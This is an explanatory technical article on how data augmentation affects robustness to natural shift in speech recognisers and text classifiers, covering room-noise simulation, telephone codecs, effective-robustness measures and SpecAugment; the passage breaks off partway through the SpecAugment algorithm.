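# Data augmentation and robustness to natural shift in speech recognition and text classification

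## Natural shift, augmentation and how robustness is measured

Data augmentation means altering training examples to give a machine-learning model more varied data than its developers collected. Engineers may mix street noise into a clean recording for speech recognition, or paraphrase a sentence or misspell one of its words for text classification. The altered copy keeps the original's transcript or label. Engineers use augmentation partly to enlarge small data sets and partly in the hope of making models robust, meaning that they stay accurate when the speech or text in actual use differs from the training data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Test data is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if it doesn't.

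### Speech recognisers and text classifiers

A speech recogniser turns a sound wave into words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the common encoder-decoder design. One neural network, the encoder, converts the sound into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Another, the decoder, produces the transcript one letter or word-piece at a time, using those vectors and the text so far. Training adjusts the weights of both networks until they give high probability to the correct transcripts of a large set of recordings. The decoder also learns patterns of language, such as which words tend to follow which, so a recogniser can fail on a new speaker because of how she sounds or what she talks about.

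The encoder's usual input is a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of sound energy with time across the columns and frequency up the rows. Software cuts the recording into overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. It then pools the frequencies into bands, narrow at low pitch and wide at high pitch to match human hearing, and takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used 80 bands for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, so ten seconds of speech become a grid of 1,000 columns by 80 rows. Changing the equipment changes the grid even when the words stay the same. Telephones transmit only frequencies below 4,000 hertz, according to the textbook's companion chapter, *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*,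 so a phone call leaves the upper rows nearly empty.

The standard score for a recogniser is the word error rate (WER), for which lower is better:

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

If a speaker says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser writes "turn of the chicken light on", two substitutions and one insertion over five words give a WER of 60%. Because insertions count, WER can exceed 100%. It also counts harmless differences of format, such as "I'm" against "I am", as errors. Radford and colleagues standardised the text before scoring and saw WER fall by up to half on several data sets, so part of the apparent loss on an unfamiliar test set may only reflect different transcription conventions.

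A text classifier sorts passages into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Software splits each passage into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into numbers. The model then computes a score for every category and returns the category with the highest score. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the main families of models. Bag-of-words models register which words occur and ignore their order. Word-embedding models give each word a vector learned from large amounts of text. Pretrained Transformers, such as Google's BERT, train first on billions of words of general text and then on labelled examples of the task, a second step called fine-tuning. The usual measure of performance is accuracy, the share of passages the model classifies correctly.

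### The kinds of natural shift

A natural shift is a difference between training and test data that no algorithm or attacker created. Five kinds matter most for speech and text.

*Accent shift* is a change in how people pronounce the language. Recognisers trained on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks, are trained mostly on careful reading. Radford and colleagues tested one such recogniser, a version of the pretrained model wav2vec 2.0, and measured a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings and 35.6% on CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers. Accent cannot explain all of that increase. The interviews are unscripted, African American English differs from the audiobooks in more than pronunciation, and the same recogniser had a WER of 28.3% on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers.

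*Channel shift* is a change in anything between the speaker's mouth and the recogniser, such as the room, microphone, codec or telephone line. The AMI corpus of recorded meetings is an unusually clean example because it contains the same kind of speech recorded by headsets and by a distant microphone. The wav2vec 2.0 recogniser had a WER of 37.0% on the headset recordings and 67.6% on the distant ones.

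*Noise shift* means that other sounds reach the microphone along with the speech. The CHiME-6 recordings come from dinner parties in real homes, with four people talking in kitchens, dining rooms and living rooms. WER on these recordings was 65.8%, although distant microphones and overlapping talk contributed to the errors along with the noise.

*Domain shift* is a change in subject matter. Hendrycks and colleagues divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, so a classifier can be trained on reviews of American restaurants and tested on reviews of Japanese ones. The task stays the same, but the dishes and much of the vocabulary change.

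*Register shift* is a change in the variety of language that suits a situation. The same researchers trained textual entailment models on transcribed phone conversations and tested them on letters. These models classify the relation between two sentences, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other.

Natural shifts tend to change several things at once, as the interviews and the dinner parties show, and collecting them is slow. Researchers therefore often create a *synthetic shift* by applying a known transformation to existing test data. For example, Radford and colleagues mixed white noise and pub noise into LibriSpeech at a range of signal-to-noise ratios (SNR, the power of the speech relative to the noise, in decibels). The pub noise is the more natural of the two, as they say. But the audiobook readers were not in a pub, so they did not raise their voices over the noise,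 and the chatter did not reach the microphone through the same room as their speech.

Under a synthetic shift, the speakers and sentences stay fixed, so any change in the error rate comes from the transformation. However, a model may have been trained on the same transformation used to test it. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, Baranger and Maison (2025) trained classifiers of one-second voice commands on speech with added noise. Their lowest error rates were 4.8% on test clips with noises from the training set, 5.5% with new recordings of the same types of noise, and 6.1% with noise from MUSAN, an unrelated public collection. The speakers in the test clips were new to the classifiers, but the clips came from the same collection as the training clips, so these figures don't measure performance on speech from another source. Good performance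 on synthetic shift need not carry over to natural shift, or the reverse. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that the connection between the two is weak at best in image recognition.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually by an automatic search, to make a model get it wrong. Taori and colleagues classify adversarial examples as synthetic shift because an algorithm produces them. It is still useful to separate them from other synthetic shifts, which apply the same recipe whatever the model under test, whereas an adversary looks for the alteration that does the most harm to a target model. The same misspelling could belong to any of the three categories. It is part of a natural shift if a customer types it, a synthetic shift if a script swaps letters at random throughout a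 test set, and an adversarial example if a program tries every possible swap and keeps the one that changes the classifier's prediction.

### What augmentation minimises, and what it assumes

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. Augmentation replaces each example with a family of altered versions and averages over those too:

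$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training inputs and $y_i$ its label or transcript; $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$; $\ell$ is the loss; and $t$ is a transformation drawn at random from a distribution $T$ that the engineer chooses. One choice of $T$, used by Baranger and Maison, mixes a random stretch of vehicle or motor noise into the speech at a random SNR between −5 and 25 decibels. At −5 decibels, the noise has about three times the power of the speech. No one computes the expectation exactly. A common approximation is to draw a new $t$ each time an example comes up, so the model sees many versions of it over many passes. If $T$ sometimes leaves the input unchanged, the model also trains on the original examples. Adversarial training replaces the average over $t$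 with a maximum, and so trains against the worst alteration it can find.

The formula refers only to the training data and $T$, so we need three further premises to conclude that minimising it will help on some natural shift.

Augmentation teaches the model to give the right answer despite the variation in $T$, which helps on other data only if they vary in a similar way. Baranger and Maison report a clear mismatch. When they added noise to the training data, the error rate of their best spectrogram-based classifier fell from 12.5% to 6.1% on speech with MUSAN noise, but rose from 2.8% to 5.4% on Common Voice, where volunteers record themselves on their own equipment. The Common Voice speakers differed from the training speakers in ways that engine noise and gunshots do not imitate.

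The transformation has to preserve the label. In the formula, $t$ changes $x_i$ but not $y_i$, so if the altered input should have a different label, training pushes the model towards a mistake. In speech, whether the label still holds depends mostly on the strength of the change, since noise has to be very loud before a transcript no longer matches what a listener can hear. Altering text is more likely to change the correct label. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of the field, cites evidence that a significant share of automatically altered texts no longer match their original labels.

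Augmentation can help only if the model does not already have the invariance, meaning that it gives the same output for $x$ and $t(x)$. If it does, the loss on the altered copy equals the loss on the original, and the extra copies correct nothing. With large pretrained models, this condition is doubtful more often than one might expect. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT on telephone transcripts for the entailment task, it scored 81.4% on telephone transcripts and 82.3% on letters, so an augmentation that made telephone talk look more like letters would have had no gap to close.

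Augmentation can also raise out-of-distribution accuracy by making a model better at the task in general. More varied examples make the training set harder to memorise, and a model that is better at the task usually does better on unfamiliar data too. This gain is real, but a larger training set of the same kind might have produced it as well. To separate the two effects, a measure of robustness has to account for in-distribution accuracy.

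### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed such a measure. Take a collection of ordinary models, with no special robustness technique, and test each of them both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts the second accuracy from the first. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its out-of-distribution accuracy minus the prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

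An invented example shows how a model can gain accuracy out of distribution and still have no effective robustness. Suppose that researchers test many ordinary classifiers trained on film reviews, and find that a classifier's odds of being right on a product review are half its odds on a film review. One classifier gets 80% of film reviews right, which is odds of 4 to 1. The pattern predicts odds of 2 to 1 on product reviews, or 67%, and the classifier scores 67%. After being retrained with paraphrases of the film reviews, it scores 90% on film reviews and 82% on product reviews, which is still what the pattern predicts.

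Effective robustness is zero here, though the makers might well announce a gain in robustness of 15 points. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and half of that is 4.5 to 1, which gives a predicted score of 82% on the product reviews. The actual score is the same. Paraphrasing made the classifier better overall, and its accuracy on product reviews rose exactly as much as it would have with any other improvement of that size.

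Now suppose another team retrains the original classifier with misspellings instead. It still scores 80% on film reviews but reaches 72% on product reviews, so its effective robustness is 72 minus 67, or 5 points. The paraphrase version is still the better choice for sorting product reviews, because it is 10 points more accurate on them. Taori and colleagues measure this benefit with *relative robustness*, the difference in out-of-distribution accuracy with and without the technique. It is 15 points for the paraphrases and 5 for the misspellings. Taori and colleagues want a useful technique to score above zero on both measures, because a technique can also have positive effective robustness while lowering accuracy both in and out of distribution.

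The drop in accuracy from one test set to the other cannot replace this calculation. In the example, adding paraphrases shrinks the drop from 13 points to 8 without producing any effective robustness. Baranger and Maison use a similar measure, a "Robustness" metric that compares how far models with and without augmentation are from equal accuracy on both test sets. Training on vehicle and motor noise scored 30.41 on Common Voice, by far the highest in their results, even though accuracy fell. The metric divides by the remaining gap, so a few models with almost no gap probably account for most of that score.

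### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness depends on $\beta$ being a good prediction, which was not guaranteed, since two models with the same in-distribution accuracy could in principle do very differently on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested over 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They found that on many shifts, plotting the models' accuracy on the shifted data against their in-distribution accuracy puts them close to a single straight line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". For 219 models, accuracy on the standard ImageNet photographs explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected replica of the test set ($R^2$ = 0.996).

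The line is straightest when both axes are rescaled to stretch the regions near 0% and 100%. One such scale is the logit, the logarithm of the odds. On logit axes, the earlier example of halving the odds is a line of slope 1, but real slopes differ. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fits a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49 for average accuracy on several shifted versions of ImageNet. That line predicts about 39% accuracy on the shifted sets for a model with 80% on ImageNet.

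Longer training, different settings and more data from the same source all move a model along the line. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of data using random subsets of 1% to 80% of a training set. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), an important property of effective robustness is that training set size alone does not affect it. A model above the line has therefore gained something that these changes do not provide.

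For some shifts, no usable line relates in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on microscope images of tissue from an unfamiliar hospital. Some synthetic shifts, such as random pixel noise, also lacked a clear linear trend. When ordinary models scatter this much, $\beta$ predicts little, so effective robustness means little too.

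The evidence for a linear relationship is much thinner for speech and text than for images. Baranger and Maison compared accuracy on clean and noisy commands for 40 models trained on clean speech and obtained an $R^2$ of 0.71, with a looser fit among the weaker models. They describe the pattern as less pronounced for speech from other corpora. In text, Miller and colleagues point to earlier work that found a near-perfect linear relationship between accuracy on a question-answering benchmark and accuracy on its replicas. The relationship looks less regular in sentiment classification, where the models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on IMDb film reviews had similar accuracies in-distribution but quite different ones out-of-distribution.

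WER can exceed 100%, and the logit is undefined for such scores. Radford and colleagues avoided fitting a line by comparing Whisper with a recogniser that had the same WER on LibriSpeech, 2.7%. Two models with the same in-distribution score have the same predicted score on any other test set, so a difference between their actual scores there is a difference in effective robustness. However, LibriSpeech was in-distribution only for the other recogniser, because Whisper did not use the benchmark's training recordings. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the usual measure "single-ID" because it relies on one in-distribution test set, and the choice of that set is open to dispute when models have different training data. Most augmentation experiments avoid this problem because the models with and without augmentation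 start from the same recordings or sentences, so one in-distribution test set serves for both.

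## Adding simulated noise, reverberation and telephone channels

Much of the transcribed speech available for training was recorded with a nearby microphone in a quiet room. A recogniser trained on it can do far worse on someone talking from across the room. *A Study of Enhancement, Augmentation, and Autoencoder Methods* (2018) reports WER increases of up to 40 percentage points. Multi-condition training is meant to reduce this gap by using speech from many acoustic conditions. Recording and transcribing people in hundreds of kitchens and offices is expensive, so engineers usually start from clean recordings and compute what a microphone would have picked up in a noisy room or at the far end of a phone line.

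### How the simulation works

The basic model of a noisy room is

$$y = x * h + g\,n$$

where $x$ is the clean speech, $h$ a room impulse response, $n$ a recording of noise, $g$ a number that sets how loud the noise is, and $y$ the simulated recording. The asterisk stands for convolution.

An impulse response is what reaches the microphone when something at the speaker's position makes a single very short click. The click itself arrives first, followed by weaker copies from the walls, floor and ceiling. Digital audio is a sequence of numbers, called samples, and we can think of each sample as a click of a certain height. Convolution puts a copy of the whole impulse response in place of every sample, scales the copy by the sample's height, and adds up the overlapping copies:

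$$(x*h)[t] = \sum_{k} h[k]\,x[t-k]$$

If $h$ is 1 at a delay of zero, 0.5 at a delay of 30 milliseconds and zero everywhere else, the result is the original speech plus a copy at half the amplitude 30 milliseconds later. A real room adds thousands of such copies. In the spectrogram, they smear each sound to the right, so a loud vowel can cover the quiet consonant after it.

The gain $g$ follows from the SNR that the engineer wants. The power of a signal is the average of its squared samples, so multiplying the noise by $g$ multiplies its power by $g^2$. If $P_s$ is the power of the speech after convolution and $P_n$ the power of the noise, then

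$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_s}{g^2P_n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad g=\sqrt{\frac{P_s}{P_n\cdot 10^{\text{SNR}/10}}}$$

Suppose the speech has a power of 0.04, the noise has a power of 0.01, and the target is 10 dB. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, so the noise power must fall to 0.004, and $g=\sqrt{0.004/0.01}\approx 0.63$. At 0 dB the two have equal power, so $g$ would be 2. These powers are averages over a whole recording, however, and a steady hum and a single slammed door with the same average power can affect the words very differently.

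In practice a simulator adds several noises, each with its own position in the room. Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) give a full procedure in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*. For each clean recording, their program picks a room at random, picks an impulse response from that room, and convolves the speech with it. It may then add *point-source noises*, each of which comes from a single spot. Each noise has an impulse response from the same room, a random starting time and an SNR of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 dB. The program may also add *isotropic noise*, which is background noise that reaches the microphone from all directions.

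### Recorded rooms and computed rooms

To measure an impulse response, engineers usually play a known signal through a loudspeaker, often a tone that rises from low to high pitch. They record it at the microphone's position and calculate the response that would turn the original signal into the recording. *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation* (2017) cites a comparison in which these sweeps, especially minute-long ones, worked better for distant speech recognition than the alternatives, partly because the method handles loudspeaker distortion better.

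Measuring impulse responses takes time in every room. Szöke, Skácel and colleagues (2019), in *Building and Evaluation of a Real Room Impulse Response Dataset*, counted only 25 rooms in all the public collections available at the time, most of them offices, meeting rooms and lecture rooms. They added eight more, with 31 microphones in each. They also cite evidence that, for adapting a recogniser, recording in more rooms helps more than recording at more positions within a room.

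A computer can produce as many rooms as anyone wants. Most simulators use the *image method*, which treats the walls as mirrors. An echo off a wall travels as far as sound would travel in a straight line from the speaker's mirror image behind that wall, so the program can replace every echo by an imaginary source and forget about the walls. Kim, Misra and colleagues (2017), in *Generation of large-scale simulated utterances in virtual rooms to train deep-neural networks*, write the impulse response as

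$$h[n]=\sum_i \frac{r^{m_i}}{d_i}\;\delta\!\left[n-\left\lceil \frac{d_i f_s}{c}\right\rceil\right]$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from source $i$ to the microphone, $m_i$ the number of walls the sound has bounced off, $r$ the fraction of its amplitude left after each bounce, $f_s$ the number of samples per second and $c$ the speed of sound. $\delta$ represents a click at the sample where the sound arrives. If a speaker stands 2 metres from the microphone, the direct sound has an amplitude of 1/2. With $r=0.8$, an echo that bounces once and travels 5 metres has an amplitude of 0.8/5, or 0.16, and arrives about 9 milliseconds later. Kim and colleagues included about 4,900 sources, real and imaginary, for every sound in the room.

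These simulated rooms are empty boxes whose walls all reflect equally well, and the speakers in them radiate sound equally in all directions. When Ko and colleagues simulated a room for which they also had a recorded response, the simulated response lacked the dense late echoes of the recorded one. Simulated responses also differ from real ones in their balance of frequencies. Tang, Meng and Manocha (2019), in *Low-frequency Compensated Synthetic Impulse Responses for Improved Far-field Speech Recognition*, filtered simulated responses to match the balance in real rooms and reported that this reduced WER by up to 8.8%. Szöke and colleagues add that existing tools offer little support for microphones behind an obstacle or hidden from view.

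### From talking styles to virtual rooms

Multi-condition training began with changes in how people spoke. In *Multi-Style Training for Robust Isolated-Word Speech Recognition*, Lippmann, Martin and Paul (1987) wanted a recogniser that would work for people under stress, who are hard to record in advance. Nine men each spoke 35 easily confused aviation words, and the recogniser learned each man's voice from five examples per word. In ordinary training, all five examples were normal speech. In multi-style training, one was normal and the other four were fast, clear, loud and spoken with the pitch of a question.

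Multi-style training cut the average error rate from 18.4% to 4.6% on the styles it included, and from 20.7% to 9.8% on a set of seven conditions, six of them new, such as anger, a demanding manual task, and loud noise in the talker's headphones. Both recognisers had five examples per word, so the gain came from variety rather than from more data. Multi-style training even helped with normal speech, though only in sessions recorded after the first. Five deliberately varied examples represented the man's voice in later weeks better than five normal ones from a single day.

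Thirty years later, Ko and colleagues used software to create the variety that had previously come from the talkers. They started with 300 hours of telephone conversations and tripled this to 900 hours by changing the speed. They tested on five hours of real speech recorded at a distance, from the ASpIRE challenge. They had 325 recorded impulse responses and simulated 20,000 for each of three ranges of room size. The table gives WERs for the simulated medium-sized rooms and for the recorded impulse responses.

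| Training data | Real distant speech | Telephone speech |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean only | 56.3% | 15.4% |
| Simulated rooms only | 39.3% | 16.4% |
| Clean and simulated rooms | 40.4% | 14.9% |
| Clean and recorded rooms | 38.6% | 14.9% |
| Clean and simulated rooms, with point-source noise | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Clean and recorded rooms, with point-source noise | 34.7% | 15.1% |

The recognisers in the last four rows were trained on twice as much audio as the others but with half as many passes over it, so the amount of training was about the same. The best simulation lowered WER by less than half a point on telephone speech, which is close to the training data, and by more than 21 points on distant speech. Ko and colleagues didn't fit a trend across ordinary models, so we can't compute the effective robustness, but it's hard to believe that an ordinary improvement of half a point on telephone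 speech would come with a gain anywhere near that large on distant speech.

The second row shows that training only on reverberant speech made the recogniser worse on telephone speech. Keeping the clean originals in the training data prevented this decline but made results on distant speech about one point worse.

More telephone speech also helped, but less than simulation did. A recogniser trained on about 1,700 hours of telephone speech before augmentation, without simulated rooms, had a WER of 40.9% on the distant recordings, compared with 34.9% for one trained on 300 hours with simulation. The two setups differ in other details, so the comparison is rough. Adding simulated rooms and point-source noise to the larger collection lowered WER to 27.0%. OpenSLR, a public archive of speech data, distributes the impulse responses and noises from these experiments.

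Google faced the same problem with Google Home, a loudspeaker that answers spoken requests from across a room, because there were no customers to record before the launch. Kim and colleagues had 18,000 hours of transcribed, fairly clean English speech and built a simulator with three million room configurations. Rooms ranged from 3 by 3 metres to 10 by 8 metres, and each contained up to three noise sources. The SNR ranged from 0 to 30 dB, with an average of 12 dB, and echoes took up to 0.9 seconds to die away. The simulator drew a new configuration each time an utterance was used in training.

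The team re-recorded about 15 hours of voice-search queries with three real devices, each in five places in a room like a living room. Training on simulated rooms cut WER to about 22% on all three devices, from between 48.7% and 56.3%. With other people talking, WER fell from 79.0% to 44.8%. On the original queries, it almost stayed the same, going from 12.02% to 11.97%. As in Ko's results, nearly all the benefit appeared under the shift the simulation was meant to imitate.

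This kind of simulation takes a lot of computation. Kim, Variani and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Implementation of the Room Simulator*, report that it used about 80% of the CPU time in Google's training system. A method that needs less computation may also do better on other shifts, since Park, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets*, found that masking parts of the spectrogram beat the simulator on all of their natural test sets.

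### Telephone bandwidth and codecs

To imitate a telephone line, the engineer also lowers the sampling rate to 8,000 samples per second, which removes everything above the telephone's 4,000-hertz limit. She then encodes and decodes the audio with the line's codec, a program that compresses sound by discarding detail.

Heymans, Davel and van Heerden (2022), in *Multi-style Training for South African Call Centre Audio*, measured the effects of downsampling and codec compression separately. Many South African call centres store their calls with a mobile-phone codec that shrinks the audio to a tenth of its size. A recogniser trained on 100 hours of full-bandwidth audiobooks had a WER of 8.9% on clean test recordings and 19.3% on the same recordings after downsampling and compression. Retraining it on the same audiobooks at the lower sampling rate reduced the WER to 11.4%, and also applying the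 codec to the training audio reduced it to 11.2%. Almost all of the increase in errors came from the missing frequencies, so an engineer could have reversed most of it knowing only that the calls were narrowband.

Noise was harder to get right. The researchers added noise from one collection to the compressed test recordings at 5 dB and trained with noise from another collection, MUSAN. Without any noise in training, WER was 28.1%. Adding MUSAN noise at 5 dB, the same level as in the test recordings, raised WER slightly to 29.3%, while adding it at 15 dB lowered it to 23.3%. The researchers suggest that the two collections spread their energy differently over time and frequency, so noise from each at the same SNR isn't equally difficult. Training on noise from the same collection as the test noise gave 19.8%, better than MUSAN noise at any level they tried. They picked 15 dB by trying four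 levels on recordings that already contained the test noise, which isn't possible when the test conditions are unknown.

The gains nearly vanished on real calls. Heymans and colleagues took 48.8 hours of already noisy, narrowband training calls from one call centre and added copies with the codec and with changes of speed. WER fell from 33.4% to 32.5% on compressed test calls from the same batch, and from 41.9% to 41.4% on calls that the centre recorded later. The researchers attribute the small gains to the close match between training and test calls, which is surely right for the first batch. But WER was more than 8 points higher on the later calls, so some shift had taken place. The augmentation did not narrow that gap, so the shift was not in the codec or the speed of talking.

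### Whether simulated tests stand in for real ones

Simulated audio can be good enough for training and still give misleading test results. The CHiME challenges, public competitions in recognising speech amid noise, have used both simulated and real recordings. According to Szöke and colleagues, the first two mixed speech into recordings of household noise. The third and fourth included both real recordings of people reading newspaper sentences on a bus, in a café, in a pedestrian area and at a street junction, and simulated recordings made by mixing clean readings with similar background noise. The fifth used recordings of real dinner parties. One conclusion of the REVERB challenge, which also had simulated and real data, was that simulating sound close to actual recordings remained an unsolved problem.

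Simulated noisy speech differs from real noisy speech partly because people who hear noise talk louder and often more clearly. Mixing noise into a quiet recording doesn't reproduce this change, called the Lombard effect. *Cepstral Domain Stress Compensation for Robust Speech Recognition* (Chen, 1987) used recordings of eight talkers who heard loud noise through earphones, so the noise changed their voices but wasn't added to the recording. A recogniser trained on their normal speech made errors on 1.0% of normal words and 19.6% of words they spoke while hearing the noise. It was a small system trained on a few examples of each word, so the size of the effect may not carry over to modern recognisers, but no choice of $h$, $g$ or $n$ can fix the problem.

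Google's re-recorded queries don't include this effect either, because the people who spoke them were never in the test room. They do test the effects of the room and the hardware, which the simulation reproduced well. The recogniser trained in virtual rooms had a WER of 19.6% on simulated test data and about 22% on the real devices, so the simulated test was only a little too easy. Szöke and colleagues likewise concluded from their experiments that convolving speech with a measured impulse response and adding the right noise can replace playing it through a loudspeaker in the room.

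Researchers disagree more about computed impulse responses. Szöke and colleagues cite an experiment in which recorded responses gave significantly better training data than computed ones, even though the computed room matched the real room as closely as possible. Ko and colleagues saw a gap of 1.8 points between the two, which shrank to 0.2 once they added point-source noises. Perhaps the noise covers the faint late echoes that the image method gets wrong. In their own tests, Szöke and colleagues found that a few recorded responses, chosen to match the target room, did about as well as many computed ones, and that combining the two did best. Matching requires knowing the target room, so computed responses make more sense for a product that will be used in millions of homes.

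Results on a real test set can also become misleading if researchers use it for too long. Szöke and colleagues draw this lesson from ASpIRE, where the development recordings varied more in microphones and the final evaluation recordings varied more in rooms. Progress on the development set did not guarantee progress on the evaluation set. Ko and colleagues' distant-speech figures are for the development set.

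### Training on noise and testing on new speakers

All of these experiments tested models on the same kind of shift that was simulated in training. The speech-command study by Baranger and Maison also tested how noise training affects performance with new speakers and different equipment, a shift that the added noise doesn't imitate.

One study varied the width and depth of five neural-network designs to get 40 classifiers, with between 20,000 and 37 million parameters. It trained each classifier separately on five versions of Google Speech Commands, a set of one-second clips totaling 25 hours. The first version was clean, the second had vehicle and motor noise in every clip, the third had explosions and gunshots, and the fourth had both kinds of noise. Each clip had the same signal-to-noise ratio in all three noisy versions, so only the type of noise differed. The fifth version used changes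 of speed and SpecAugment, which masks random blocks of the spectrogram.

The noisy tests used clips from the same collection at 5 dB. For new speakers, Baranger and Maison took 28,000 clips of digits, "yes" and "no" from Common Voice, and 4,000 clips of digits from an older Texas Instruments collection. The table shows the error rate of the best classifier in each setting. HuBERT is a network pretrained on a large amount of untranscribed speech. In the last row, its output replaces the mel spectrogram as the classifier's input.

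| Input and training | Clean | Seen noise | New recordings, same noise types | MUSAN noise | Texas Instruments | Common Voice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mel spectrogram, clean | 2.7% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Mel spectrogram, noise | 2.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| HuBERT, noise | 1.5% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 6.8% | 0.02% | 2.0% |

The spectrogram classifiers became more accurate on clean clips from the training collection but less accurate on the new speakers in Common Voice, which is the opposite of effective robustness.

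The averages over all 40 classifiers show the same pattern. Baranger and Maison add the change in accuracy on clean clips to the change on the shifted test. With vehicle and motor noise, this sum averaged +18 points on seen noise, +5 on MUSAN and −6 on Common Voice. With both types of noise, it averaged −9 on Common Voice.

One possible reason is that every clip in the noisy versions contained noise, although at 25 dB the noise is faint. Ko and colleagues had a similar loss on telephone speech when they trained only on reverberant audio, and it disappeared when they added the clean recordings back. Baranger and Maison did not try a mixture of clean and noisy clips, so their results don't show that training with noise necessarily hurts performance on new speakers.

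SpecAugment had smaller effects in both directions. The same sum was +5 points for seen noise and +3 for MUSAN. But SpecAugment was the only alteration that didn't lower the sum for the new speakers, which was +1 point on the Texas Instruments clips and +0.6 on Common Voice.

The HuBERT row seems to combine good results on noisy clips with good results on new speakers, and Baranger and Maison conclude that switching to HuBERT features can reduce the harm noise training does to performance on new speakers. But the table has no row for HuBERT with clean training, so some or all of the improvement on Common Voice may come from the pretraining. When they trained on clean clips, HuBERT improved performance on average, but one of the convolutional networks did better with spectrograms than with the smaller HuBERT model. On the noisy tests, the best spectrogram classifier trained on noise was still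 slightly ahead.

The formula for their Robustness score shows how it could reach 30.41 on Common Voice while accuracy fell. It averages the ratio of each classifier's gap between clean and shifted accuracy before augmentation, $d_i$, to the gap afterwards, $d_i'$:

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_i}{d_i'}-1$$

Suppose a classifier has 96% accuracy on clean commands and 92% on Common Voice, and after noise training it has 90% and 89.9%. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 0.1, so the ratio is 40 and the score is 39, although the classifier has become worse on both tests. The ratio grows without limit as the second gap approaches zero, and a few extreme values can dominate a plain average. If 30 of the 40 classifiers didn't change and the gap for the other ten shrank from 5 points to 0.04, the average score would be about 31, close to the actual score for vehicle and motor noise. The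 scores for gunshots alone and for both noises together were 0.90 and 2.20, which also suggests that a few near-zero gaps produced the large score. A median would have been safer, and effective robustness would have avoided the division.

### Detectors of synthetic speech

Acoustic augmentation is even less predictable when the task is to tell real voices from computer-generated ones. For *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild*, Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) built ShiftySpeech, a benchmark of over 3,000 hours that varies the language, speaking style, recording conditions and method of synthesis. They trained detectors on one speaker's voice and one *vocoder*, the component of a speech synthesiser that produces the sound wave. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misclassifies the same proportion of real and fake speech.

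Adding noise meant to help with compressed audio lowered the error rate from 1.22% to 0.78% on Japanese speech and from 9.08% to 8.44% on audiobooks. It raised the rate from 10.67% to 15.74% on Mandarin and from 17.17% to 18.70% on YouTube recordings. Distortions that imitate microphones and transmission lines lowered the rate on Mandarin to 9.64% but raised it on the other five test sets, with the largest increase on podcasts, from 8.35% to 12.00%. Garg and colleagues found the increases on YouTube and podcasts surprising, since YouTube compresses its audio and podcasters use many different microphones.

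This may be because the tasks depend on different information in the sound. Words remain intelligible through a fair amount of noise, so a recogniser can learn to ignore it. A detector of synthetic speech may depend on faint traces left by a vocoder, and added noise can mask those traces in a clip that is still correctly labelled "synthetic".

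## Masking parts of the spectrogram

SpecAugment masks random blocks of the log-mel spectrogram during training and leaves the transcript unchanged, so the recogniser has to transcribe every word from incomplete audio. Simulating a noisy room requires noise recordings, impulse responses and some idea of where people will use the recogniser, but SpecAugment requires none of these. *SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea from Cutout, which blanks out patches of training images.

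### The algorithm

SpecAugment treats the spectrogram as an image with $\tau$ columns, one per time frame, and $\nu$ rows, one per frequency band. Each time an utterance comes up in training, SpecAugment applies three alterations using new random numbers.

*Time warping* stretches one part of the utterance and squeezes the rest, so the total length stays the same. The program picks a frame $w_0$ at least $W$ frames from either end, picks a displacement $w$ between $-W$ and $W$, and moves the frame by that amount. If we number the frames from 0 to $L$, the frame at position $t$ moves to

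$$t'=\begin{cases}t\left(1+\dfrac{w}{w_0}\right) & \text{if } t\le w_0\\[2ex]L-(L-t)\left(1-\dfrac{w}{L-w_0}\right) & \text{if } t>w_0\end{cases}$$

In a 10-second utterance with a frame every 10 milliseconds, setting $w_0=400$ and $w=40$ stretches the first 4 seconds of speech to 4.4 seconds and compresses the last 6 seconds to 5.6.

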